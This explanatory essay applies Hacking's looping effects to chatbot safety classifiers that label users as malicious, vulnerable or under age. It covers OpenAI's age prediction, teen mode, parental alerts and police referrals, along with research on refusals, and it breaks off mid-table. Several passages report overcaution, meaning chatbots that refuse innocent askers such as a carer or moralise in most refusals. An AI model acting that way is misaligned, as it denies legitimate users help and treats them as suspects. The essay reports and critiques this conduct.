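# Looping effects when AI safety systems classify users as malicious or vulnerable

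## What is a looping effect?

A looping effect occurs when classifying people changes them, and the change then alters the classification or the knowledge behind it. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the effect in the 1990s, in work on categories from psychiatry and social science such as multiple personality and child abuse. Companies that run chatbots now classify people too. They use classifiers, which are models that assign a request, conversation or account to a category, to identify users who look malicious or vulnerable. Depending on the result, they refuse requests or warn, restrict, ban or report users. Hacking based his theory on clinics, schools and government offices, so applying it to software takes some care.

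In an invented example, a man who looks after his dying father asks a chatbot how much morphine would be too much. The classifier scores the message as probable drug abuse, and the chatbot refuses. He asks again, claiming to be a pharmacology student, and gets an answer. Months later, the company uses logged conversations to train its next classifier, and includes his second message as an example of either an innocent student or an abuser posing as one. Both labels are wrong, because he is a carer. The first classifier's score led him to reword his question, and the reworded question now helps train the next classifier. But he may have changed only his wording, and on Hacking's account it matters a great deal whether he himself changed.

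### Hacking's account

In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) described how a new scientific classification can bring a new way of being a person into existence. He called this "making up people", a phrase from a talk he gave in 1983 and published in 1986. The looping effect happens afterwards, when experts study and treat the people in the class and those people change, so that "they are not quite the same kind of people as before". Hacking called them moving targets.

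In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) calls a category an interactive kind if the people it classifies can become aware of it and change how they act. One of his examples is the woman refugee, who can learn that boards, schools and social workers classify her as one, and act accordingly. "Quark" is an indifferent kind, since calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Indifferent kinds can still be harmful. Plutonium kills people, but its classification has no effect on how it behaves. The distinction rests on the claim that what people can intend to do, and what sort of person they can set out to be, depends on the descriptions available where they live. A new category adds a description, which gives people something new to be or to avoid being.

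Multiple personality was Hacking's first and easiest case. By his account, a few sensational patients appeared around 1970 whose behaviour resembled something doctors had described a century earlier and mostly forgotten. Some psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. At first they had two or three personalities each, as expected, but within a decade the average was seventeen. The higher number of personalities became part of the standard set of symptoms, and therapists began drawing out more "alters" as part of the treatment. Psychiatrists also settled on a cause, early sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients who knew this recovered memories of it. In 1983 Hacking had confidently said that there would never be "split" bars like gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

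Films and books helped spread the idea of multiple personality. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) retells Hacking's earlier account, in which most new patients had three personalities after a film about a woman known as Eve, who had three, and the average jumped to sixteen after a book and a film about Sybil, who had sixteen. The timing is striking, but this is historical evidence with no comparison group, and a therapist who looks for more personalities will probably find more, even in a patient who has not changed.

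Hacking asked readers to agree only that multiple personality was not a way to experience oneself and live among friends, employers and counsellors in 1955, and that by 1985 it was. He did not ask them to accept the stronger claim that "there were no multiple personalities in 1955", because he thought it pointless to argue about whether the disorder is real. Similarly, one can ask whether being a "flagged user" of a chatbot has become a way to be a person without first deciding how many flagged users meant harm.

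In Hacking's account, a looping effect depends on more than a name. It involves five interacting elements: the classification, the people classified, the institutions, the knowledge about those people, and the experts who produce and apply that knowledge. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, a professional society, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. By knowledge he means whatever is accepted as knowledge at the time, even if it is badly mistaken. On an AI service, the institution is the company with its enforcement rules, and much of the knowledge is in training data and model weights. Institutions also help define the category. School systems use set criteria to identify children with developmental problems, and those criteria come to define what counts as autistic. Similarly, the score above which a company treats an account as high-risk helps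 define what counts as high-risk.

Hacking uses the "child viewer" of television, a closer parallel to the vulnerable user, to show how an interactive kind might form. Researchers start to treat children who watch television as a distinct kind of person with particular risks. Parents start treating their own children as child viewers, and an inventor builds a chip that blocks unsuitable programmes. The children know what adults think about this, and they adapt to the theories or reject them. The studies then need revising because the children have changed. Hacking offers this as a sketch of an argument, not as a finding.

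### Three links, and what is left when one is missing

Hacking's examples have three steps. The label reaches the person, the person changes, and the change affects the data or the definition of the category. If any step is missing, the process is not a looping effect but something else, usually something that already has a name.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief about a situation prompts behaviour that makes the belief true. In his best-known example, depositors hear that a sound bank is failing and queue to withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. Nobody has to revise the meaning of "insolvent" or their general picture of insolvent banks afterwards. A looping effect does require a revision of this kind. It can also work in the opposite direction, since people may resist a description as easily as conform to it.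 The two ideas overlap when a label pushes people towards its stereotype and the record of their conduct then reinforces that stereotype.

Labelling theory comes from the sociology of crime and deviance. In 1951, Edwin Lemert distinguished primary deviance, the original rule-breaking, which may have any number of causes, from secondary deviance, the rule-breaking that results from the label itself. Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people. If a company closed a user's account for attempted misuse when the user was only curious, and the user began misusing AI systems as a result, that would be secondary deviance. How often labels have this effect is an empirical question for criminologists. Even a clear case would include only the label and the change in conduct it caused, whereas a looping effect also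 requires the new conduct to reach the classifiers, human or automated, and change what they count as rule-breaking or believe about rule-breakers.

Gaming means changing what the classifier sees without changing the underlying intent or condition. The carer who invents an exam is gaming, because his question and his reason for asking it stay the same. His reworded message still enters the training data, so gaming can supply the last link without the middle one. Someone who looks only at the data can easily mistake it for looping.

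The distinction is not sharp. Hacking thought that people who know how others classify them may change how they live, either to fit the category or to escape it, and he counted both as looping. Rewording one prompt falls well short of changing how one lives. But if the carer stops mentioning his father to any chatbot, comes to expect suspicion, and begins to think of himself as someone with something to hide, he has changed. There is probably no exact point at which a habit of disguise becomes a change in the person, and counting only reworded prompts could not reveal it.

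### Must the person know about the label?

Hacking gives conflicting answers about whether people must know how they are classified for a looping effect to occur. The question matters for AI services because a service can act on its classification of a user without telling him. When the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that microbes also respond to human classification, by evolving resistance to the drugs people aim at them, Hacking replied that microbes do not do so because they are aware of anything, which makes awareness a requirement. Yet in the same book he says that women refugees who speak no English can acquire the characteristics of the category, as part of a group, because others classify them that way. He also describes classrooms for hyperactive children with bare walls, curtained windows, desks set far apart and a teacher in a plain black dress. The classification affected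 the children through the room, whether or not they had ever heard the word "hyperactive".

Drabek (2010), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, questions the role of awareness in Hacking's theory. Hacking had said that "interactive" describes classifications, not the things classified. If so, the microbe's lack of awareness is irrelevant, and "disease-causing bacteria" is an interactive classification too. If awareness does matter, the theory amounts to the familiar observation that people are self-aware and bacteria are not. Drabek adds that autism is a difficult case for the awareness requirement, since some autistic people may not understand the diagnosis at all. He suggests that carers and doctors treat them differently because of the diagnosis, and that they change in response. Hacking would not have objected much to that, since his own account of autism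 centers on the family, which for years had to live with the doctrine that cold mothers caused the condition.

Drabek repairs the idea by widening it to cover people who conform to new expectations without thinking about them, as well as those who reflect on a label. The wider version also covers classifications that lead to further classifications, as "homosexual" led to "heterosexual" and then "bisexual". This version is the one to apply to AI services. A user who finds that a chatbot has become more cautious with him may infer how it has classified him, which makes the classification an implied label, or he may simply get used to asking for less. Either could count as the label affecting him.

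The definition of a looping effect should still exclude selection, which is present in the microbe case along with a lack of awareness. Antibiotics change a bacterial population largely by killing the susceptible strains. A company that closes flagged accounts can change its user population in the same way, because the remaining users are those the classifier missed or never suspected. The next training set will look different although no individual has changed. Selection can damage a classifier as much as looping does, but it needs a different remedy, because kinder wording in a ban notice would not affect it.

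### Are categories of people special?

Philosophers have mostly debated Hacking's theory as a theory of natural kinds, which are categories, such as gold, electrons and tigers, that support laws and reliable predictions. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds*, took his central claim to be that human kinds are fundamentally distinct from natural kinds, and argued that he had not shown this. By 2007, Hacking had replied that the two classes are not defined clearly enough to be called distinct or not distinct. He stopped treating interactive kinds as a separate class but still held that classifications interact with the people classified. Others doubt the boundary because, they argue, feedback from classification also occurs outside the human world. Their usual example is domesticated animals, which breeders change by sorting them.

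One argument for a difference is that people, unlike animals, act on descriptions. *Hacking and Human Kinds* (Lambert, 2006), an undergraduate essay, defends Hacking by arguing that a new description opens up new things to do and be, and that each person has to take a stand on it. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a given case.

A company that retrains classifiers faces the narrower question of whether patterns found in last year's flagged users will hold for next year's. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, thinks Hacking was far too pessimistic about this kind of prediction, because he moved from the true claim that people react to classifications to the much stronger claim that the classifications must then be revised. A woman who learns that she has depression may feel and behave differently without psychiatrists having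 to change their criteria for depression or their knowledge of it. Tsou counts a case as looping only if a significant number of people under the label change in a uniform way, so that the meaning of the category needs revising. He accepts that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, and thinks each case has to be checked separately.

The distinction is useful because it excludes cases where a user is merely annoyed. But requiring uniformity may be too strict for software. A psychiatric manual changes when a committee rewrites it, and the committee needs a clear pattern to act on. A retrained classifier changes with its data even if no one has noticed a pattern, so smaller and messier changes can affect it.

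Tsou also argues that some categories are anchored by a fact that people's reactions to being classified cannot change. Doctors define Down syndrome, for example, by an extra twenty-first chromosome. AI safety categories vary in how firmly they are anchored. "Under age" is anchored by date of birth. Fifteen-year-olds might write differently once they know that a system is guessing their age, which would change the cues available to the system but not who counts as under age. "Malicious" depends on intent, which nobody observes directly, and on a policy that the company can rewrite. "Vulnerable" depends partly on medical conditions and partly on a judgement about how someone is coping. If Tsou is right, looping should change the meaning of "malicious" more readily than that of "under age".

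### Feedback that strengthens a category, and feedback that weakens it

Looping does not always make a category less reliable, although the phrase "moving target" suggests that it does. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) argues that the debate has focused on whether human categories stay stable over time, and so cannot account for the problems that stabilising feedback poses for knowledge. Such feedback could also affect a safety classifier. If users become evasive and hostile because a service treats them as malicious, those behaviours will predict the label better with each retraining, and the classifier's measured accuracy will rise. The company could not tell from the accuracy figure that it had helped to create the pattern.

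Looping can also weaken a classification. Drabek imagines an American who reads about American individualism, dislikes the description and tries to become more communal. If enough people did the same, the description would become false. According to Hacking, looping destroyed the categories named by the slang words "hip" and "square", because people at risk of seeming square did their best to be hip, and the hip moved on to something else.

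A loop can also widen a category. Some children diagnosed with autism acquired language and social skills as they grew up, which Hacking argues gave rise to the idea of a high-functioning autistic person. Adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in that idea.

Hacking's conjecture about schizophrenia comes closest to what might happen with a chatbot, because it depends on what people are willing to disclose. Early in the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler was not alarmed by his patients' hallucinations, so they talked about them freely. By the late 1930s such reports were so common that another psychiatrist, Kurt Schneider, put hearing voices at the top of his list of symptoms. Later, according to Hacking, people came to see schizophrenia as an undesirable diagnosis, and hallucinations lost their central place in the manuals. If he is right, the experts'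 reaction to a disclosure affected how often they heard it, and that frequency then shaped the definition. A service that refuses users who mention an illness or a dark mood could be altering its own evidence in the same way, though we can't tell from the psychiatric history alone whether it is.

Fellows expects AI to slow looping down. Her argument is philosophical and uses no data about users. She says AI tools are mimics, things of an indifferent kind that designers have made to look interactive. People who resist a doctor's label can organise and force a revision, as gay activists did, but a mimic cannot respond to resistance. This is true of a model whose weights stay fixed, but less so of a service that retrains on its users' conversations. Such a service does respond, but late, to many conversations at once, and without anyone having to notice that a user objected.

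### A test for particular cases

Four questions sort most cases. They need different evidence, and a service's own logs will rarely answer all of them.

1. **Did the people change, or only the count?** An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children in every 10,000. By 2006, as Hacking reported in *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, surveys of American children gave 57. Wider definitions and more alert schools account for some unknown part of that rise. On an AI service, a lower threshold or a rewritten policy can multiply "malicious users" overnight, and a wave of bans can thin them out.

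2. **Would they have changed anyway?** Obesity is Hacking's contrast case: however one defines it, more people are obese than ever before. To blame the label for a rise like that, one would need a comparison with similar people who never received it. A new street drug or a frightening news story will alter what people ask a chatbot, flagged or not. That is ordinary change over time.

3. **If the classifier vanished tomorrow, would the new behaviour last?** Someone who is gaming would go back to plain wording at once. Someone who has come to see himself differently, or has stopped asking for help, probably would not. This is a rough guide, because people who comply only out of fear may also revert.

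4. **Did the change get back to the category?** It has to show up in the training data, the threshold, the written definition or what the staff believe about such users. Otherwise the label has affected people, perhaps badly, without any loop.

The carer passes the last question but fails the third, so his case is gaming that incidentally affects the data. But if enough refused carers pose as pharmacology students, the next classifier may treat pharmacology students as suspects. A real student would then be refused through no fault of her own, and her response could start a looping effect.

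## How do AI services decide that a user is malicious, at risk or under age?

In the example of the carer, the classifier scored only his question about morphine. Most safety decisions on AI services start with a single message. But companies also score whole conversations and accounts, which can produce a person-level label, a judgement attached to the user that affects his later conversations. OpenAI has publicly described most of the steps for ChatGPT, though it has released few figures on how often each one happens or goes wrong.

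### From one message to a person

A classifier usually gives each message a score, such as an 80% probability that the writer wants help with violence. The company picks a threshold and acts on any message that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also more innocent ones. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company runs automated tools on prompts, uploads and ChatGPT's replies. When the tools flag something, OpenAI usually warns the user or blocks the reply. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases of egregious behaviour it bans the account.

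Because the tools check replies as well as prompts, an innocent question can lead to a block if the model starts to answer it unsafely. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes classifiers that block replies contrary to the model's safety training. The company is judging the answer, as it also does in some safety training, but a user who sees a blocked reply may well think the company is judging them.

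A single message is weak evidence of what someone intends. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and says the company has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns. This should help to catch someone who plans an attack in small steps, but patterns can mislead too. Suppose the carer asks on Monday about morphine doses, on Wednesday about how long dying takes and on Friday about inheritance tax. These are natural questions for a man whose father is dying, but together they look like preparation for a murder.

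OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Unlike a hash match, most judgements about violence or distress involve guessing the user's state of mind.

Trained staff then review flagged accounts and conversations. They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers have more context than a classifier that scores one message, but that context is mostly text from the same user, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention asking users what they meant.

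### Why most flagged users may be harmless

Review is needed partly because a classifier can flag more harmless users than dangerous ones when dangerous users are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has one million users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. If its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 950 dangerous users and 9,990 harmless ones.

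- Of the 1,000 dangerous users, the classifier flags 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 others, it flags 9,990.
- The share of flagged users who are dangerous is 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990), or about 9%.

The other 91% are false positives, people flagged although they don't belong to the category. The classifier is fairly accurate, but harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 harmless users. If only 1 user in 100,000 were dangerous, the original classifier would flag roughly 10,000 people to find nine or ten.

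Human review can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers kept 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 855 dangerous users and about 500 harmless ones would remain, so 63% of the remaining flags would be right. That calculation assumes reviewers are equally good at clearing every kind of harmless user, but they may misjudge the same cases as the classifier, since both read the same words. The carer's three questions, for example, would worry many reviewers. OpenAI's April post doesn't give the share of flags that its reviewers dismiss, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real numbers.

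The same accuracy gives a very different result for age. If 10% of the million users were under 18, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of adults would flag 95,000 minors and 9,000 adults, so about 91% of its flags would be right. "Under age" may therefore be a much more reliable label than "dangerous" even when the two classifiers are equally accurate. It could still be wrong about millions of adults. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, and if 900 million of them were adults, a 1% error rate would mislabel nine million.

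Repeated scoring also raises the chance that a harmless user is flagged. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages at random, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A company can allow for this by acting only after several flags, which protects someone who once phrased something badly. But errors are unlikely to be random. A crime novelist might trigger the classifier every week for the same innocent reason, while most people never trigger it, and waiting for several flags would do little to protect the novelist.

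### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's responses range from a blocked reply to a police referral, and some depend more than others on a judgement about the person.

| Response | What it depends on | How long it lasts | What the user learns | How to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reply or warning | One prompt, upload or reply | That exchange | A refusal or a notice about the rules | Reword the request |
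| Switch to another model | One message | That message | The model's name, on asking | No set procedure |
| More cautious answers | Warning signs in recent chats | Not specified | Perhaps only a vaguer answer | No set procedure |
| Ended chat | Signs of fixation on violence | That chat, though it can count towards a pause | The chat closes | Not specified |
| Paused account | Several ended chats | Temporary | Loss of access | Possibly an appeal |
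| Teen mode | Stated or predicted age | Until the age category changes | An email and a prompt, if a new prediction moves an adult account | Selfie or identity document |
| Ban | A serious violation | No end date specified | Loss of access | Appeal |
| Alert to a parent | Signs of acute distress on a linked teen account | The parent keeps the information | Not specified | No set procedure |
| Police referral | Imminent, credible risk to others | Police keep the information | Perhaps nothing until police act | Police or courts |

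In September 2025, OpenAI began to send some sensitive messages to a slower reasoning model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and worked message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. A user who did not ask might notice only a change in tone.

A newer safeguard is to give some users more cautious answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a post of 30 October 2026 in which OpenAI announced safeguards due to start rolling out within weeks. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT is to be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. The judgement carries over from one chat to the next, so a man who asks about garden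 chemicals today could get a vague answer because of something he wrote last week, and he would have no obvious way to know that.

OpenAI is also working to apply these stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. A teenager and a suspected attacker would then get similar answers for different reasons, and neither could tell from the answer alone how OpenAI had classified them.

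Other limits in the October post require no judgement about the user. ChatGPT is to give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This will frustrate some historians. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people can still ask how the attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs.

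A ban is more clearly aimed at a person. OpenAI may close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, which requires linking the accounts to one person. The user can ask OpenAI to review the decision. Companies also judge some people favourably, for example by giving vetted security researchers access that they deny to others.

The categories can also overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These interventions treat the same user as a possible danger and as someone who may want to stop.

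### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. None of these signals proves a user's age, since a night-shift nurse studying for an exam might keep similar hours to a teenage student and ask similar questions.

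The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an account may later move from the adult version to the teen version. When that happens, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT, and the account stays active. Users can look up their age category in the settings. Age is an unusually visible label, since the October post describes no similar page where users could check whether their recent chats had raised concerns about violence.

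An adult placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives age information but not the images. Once an adult is verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who would rather not verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections, and anyone can email OpenAI to object to how it uses data for age prediction.

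OpenAI says that when it is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the safer version. This reduces the number of teenagers who get adult answers, but it also puts more adults in the safer version by mistake. The number of additional adults is unknown because, as Bot Mutiny points out, the October post has no figures on users placed in the wrong version.

### What teen mode changes, and whether it switches on

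OpenAI launched the current version of these protections, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It automatically applies to people who give an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also has a study mode that guides pupils through problems, and it reminds users to take breaks. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

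Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes ChatGPT's teen mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts. The mode does not use a separate model. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, and some of its funding comes from companies whose products it tests. Its staff ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

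Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers also tried to trigger the age predictor. Using accounts registered to adults, they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week that suggested a younger user, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to teen mode. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot replied with a remark about how people develop at that age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

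So the chatbot could use a stated age in its reply without the account's category changing. This may be deliberate, since people can easily lie about their age in a chat. A week may also be too short for the predictor, which uses account history as one of its signals. But the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt, unless OpenAI strongly trusts the birth date given at sign-up.

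Even on accounts in teen mode, the label did not consistently improve the answers. ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that teen mode caused these drops, because OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks.

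### When ChatGPT alerts a parent

Parents can link their account to their teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for accounts it deactivates over violence, and in August it announced alerts related to eating disorders. By late October, it was still working on alerts for paused accounts.

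The institute tested parental alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is.

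If that is right, an alert reflects a judgement about the person over time, and a teenager who described a crisis for the first time on a new account would be the least likely to trigger one. But four alerts are weak evidence. OpenAI disclosed after the tests that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, although Fowler says that alerts were still failing to arrive well after that. An outside tester also cannot tell whether the classifier missed a conversation or a human reviewer read it and decided against an alert.

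Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises tests by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, in which ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a simulated child appeared to be in crisis. The Center is a campaigning organisation whose research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, but its finding agrees with the institute's.

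Missing alerts matter because parents may assume that no alert means their child is fine. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who believe the announcements will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. False alerts are also a problem, because parents will remember the message even if OpenAI later corrects the score in its own system.

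### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI refers users to the police when their conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff first investigate each case using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. After the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI made the criteria more flexible, so that a user can be referred without having named a target, a method and a time. People who plan violence do not always write out the whole plan, so requiring all three details would miss some of them. The change will presumably also lead to more referrals of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

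In the October post, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. With over a billion weekly users, that is about one referral for every five million of them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or type of threat. OpenAI also did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We therefore cannot tell from the number whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

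One case that OpenAI cited shows what a referral can lead to. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, played along with a story or tried to calm him down.

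Reports about child sexual abuse are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material. That is roughly 300 times the rate of the police referrals, though one person can generate several reports. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they become aware of, and hash-matching can identify known images. Referrals for violence depend much more on predicting what somebody will do.

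### What Anthropic and Google do

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says in its help page *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations. This in effect labels the person, but the user can lose the label through later conduct, without winning an appeal. Avoiding violations may be harder, however, if the filters now flag more of what the user writes.

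Claude is for adults only, so users classed as under age face a harsher result there than on ChatGPT. Anthropic explained in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that its classifiers flag people who say in a chat that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A Claude user could therefore lose his account over a sentence that made no difference to the adult accounts in the Common Sense Media tests. The same post described a classifier that detects conversations about suicide and self-harm and triggers a banner with crisis contacts.

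Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI's age prediction is on YouTube. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* compares the two. In August 2025, YouTube began estimating American users' ages from their searches, viewing history and account age. Like OpenAI's system, it could disregard a stated birthday, and adults could correct a mistake with an identity document, a selfie or a credit card. For developers who use its Gemini models, Google's 2025 policy was to keep prompts and outputs for 55 days to check for misuse. Authorised staff could review flagged material, and Google's responses escalated from contacting the developer to temporary limits, suspension and account closure.

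On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective from 12 November, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban created a new category of user, people who can be in breach of Anthropic's terms for abusing a model. Since 2025 some Claude models had already been able to end persistently abusive conversations, but the user could start a new chat at once. The new rule covers only extreme cases, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

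The rule is hard to apply to a single message because "sustained" requires a history and "needless" requires a judgment about the user's motive. A bored teenager, a novelist and a researcher testing how Claude responds to insults could all type the same words.

In Hacking's terms, the rule adds a description under which people can act. Someone who insulted a chatbot for an hour could already be described as unpleasant or as wasting time, but he can now also be described as a user who is cruel to AI models. He may reject that description, feel ashamed of it or try to fit it. At the start of December 2026, the rule had been in force for barely three weeks, which was too short a time to know whether many users had reacted in any of these ways.

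## Does a refusal tell people what kind of person they are taken for?

Users of an AI service rarely see the score or category a classifier has given them. They see a refusal and have to guess the reason. When the chatbot refuses to answer the carer's question about morphine, he might decide that the company has a rule about drug doses or that the software is faulty. He might also decide that the service takes him for an addict, a poisoner or a man about to kill himself, each of which would be an implied label.

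The wording of the refusal probably affects which explanation he settles on. If the chatbot only says that it can't help, he has little evidence for any explanation. If it mentions guidelines on dosage advice, he can blame the company. A remark that misusing opioids is dangerous and wrong comes closer to an accusation. If the chatbot gives him a suicide hotline number, it isn't accusing him of anything, but he can still tell that the service suspects he is at risk of suicide.

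### Moral judgement in refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified refusals along these lines. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to code the 77% of replies that didn't do what the prompt asked. They started from the sociological idea of "face", the image of oneself that a person presents to others. Refusing someone threatens their face, so people usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an excuse. The reason given also affects who gets the blame. "I can't" puts it on the speaker, "I'm not allowed to" on whoever made the rule, and "that would be wrong" on the person who asked.

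The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals, cited company policy in 6%, claimed inability in 1% and gave no reason in 23%. Thirteen of the 16 models described the request or the intent behind it as wrong in more than half of their refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 91%.

Refusals from OpenAI's models became much less apologetic and more judgemental. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and called the request wrong in 4%, while GPT-5.3, released in early 2026, apologised in 4% and called the request wrong in 61%. Anthropic's models also stopped apologising over roughly the same period, but their refusals had been judgemental from the start. None of the 16 models hedged. More recent models may refuse differently.

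Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that many opened with an apology followed by moral instruction about what was "important" and "not appropriate". She argues that this raises the stakes of the exchange. A user who wanted information now has a moral lesson to accept or dispute.

It's unclear how often such lessons amount to a label. Li and colleagues count a refusal as negative if it condemns either the requested act or the user's intent, but a user can be told that an act is illegal without feeling called a criminal. All 200 prompts were also harmful, so some of the criticism was deserved. The figures don't show how often models moralise at people like the carer, whose questions only resemble harmful ones.

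Suggesting a helpline that users didn't ask for can also label them. When Li and colleagues asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested that anyone with thoughts of harming others see a mental health professional. When asked for chatrooms that share child abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number of a helpline for people attracted to children. Li and colleagues think such replies treat the user as ill or deviant and may provoke as much resentment as open criticism.

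That seems too harsh on the second reply, because many people who make that request are the people the helpline exists for. The first reply is more doubtful, since a thriller writer could easily have asked about the knife. But both replies began their offer of help with "if", which leaves the user free to decide that the offer doesn't apply.

The models' refusals were gentlest on suicide and self-harm, but about 40% of those still described the request as wrong. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who seek mental health support may experience a refusal as part of a continuing relationship with the chatbot.

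### How people rate different refusals

Li and colleagues analysed what models wrote but did not study how people reacted to it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reactions experimentally in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each of 480 participants in the United States put eight questions to simulated chatbots and rated the replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance. This produced 3,840 ratings.

Every question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. For half the participants, the chatbot answered in full when the motive was innocent and refused when it was malicious. For the other half, it did the reverse.

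The study compared a full answer with four kinds of refusal. The average ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are sums of the published regression coefficients.

| Reply | What the participant saw | Satisfaction | Frustration | Feeling hurt or distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
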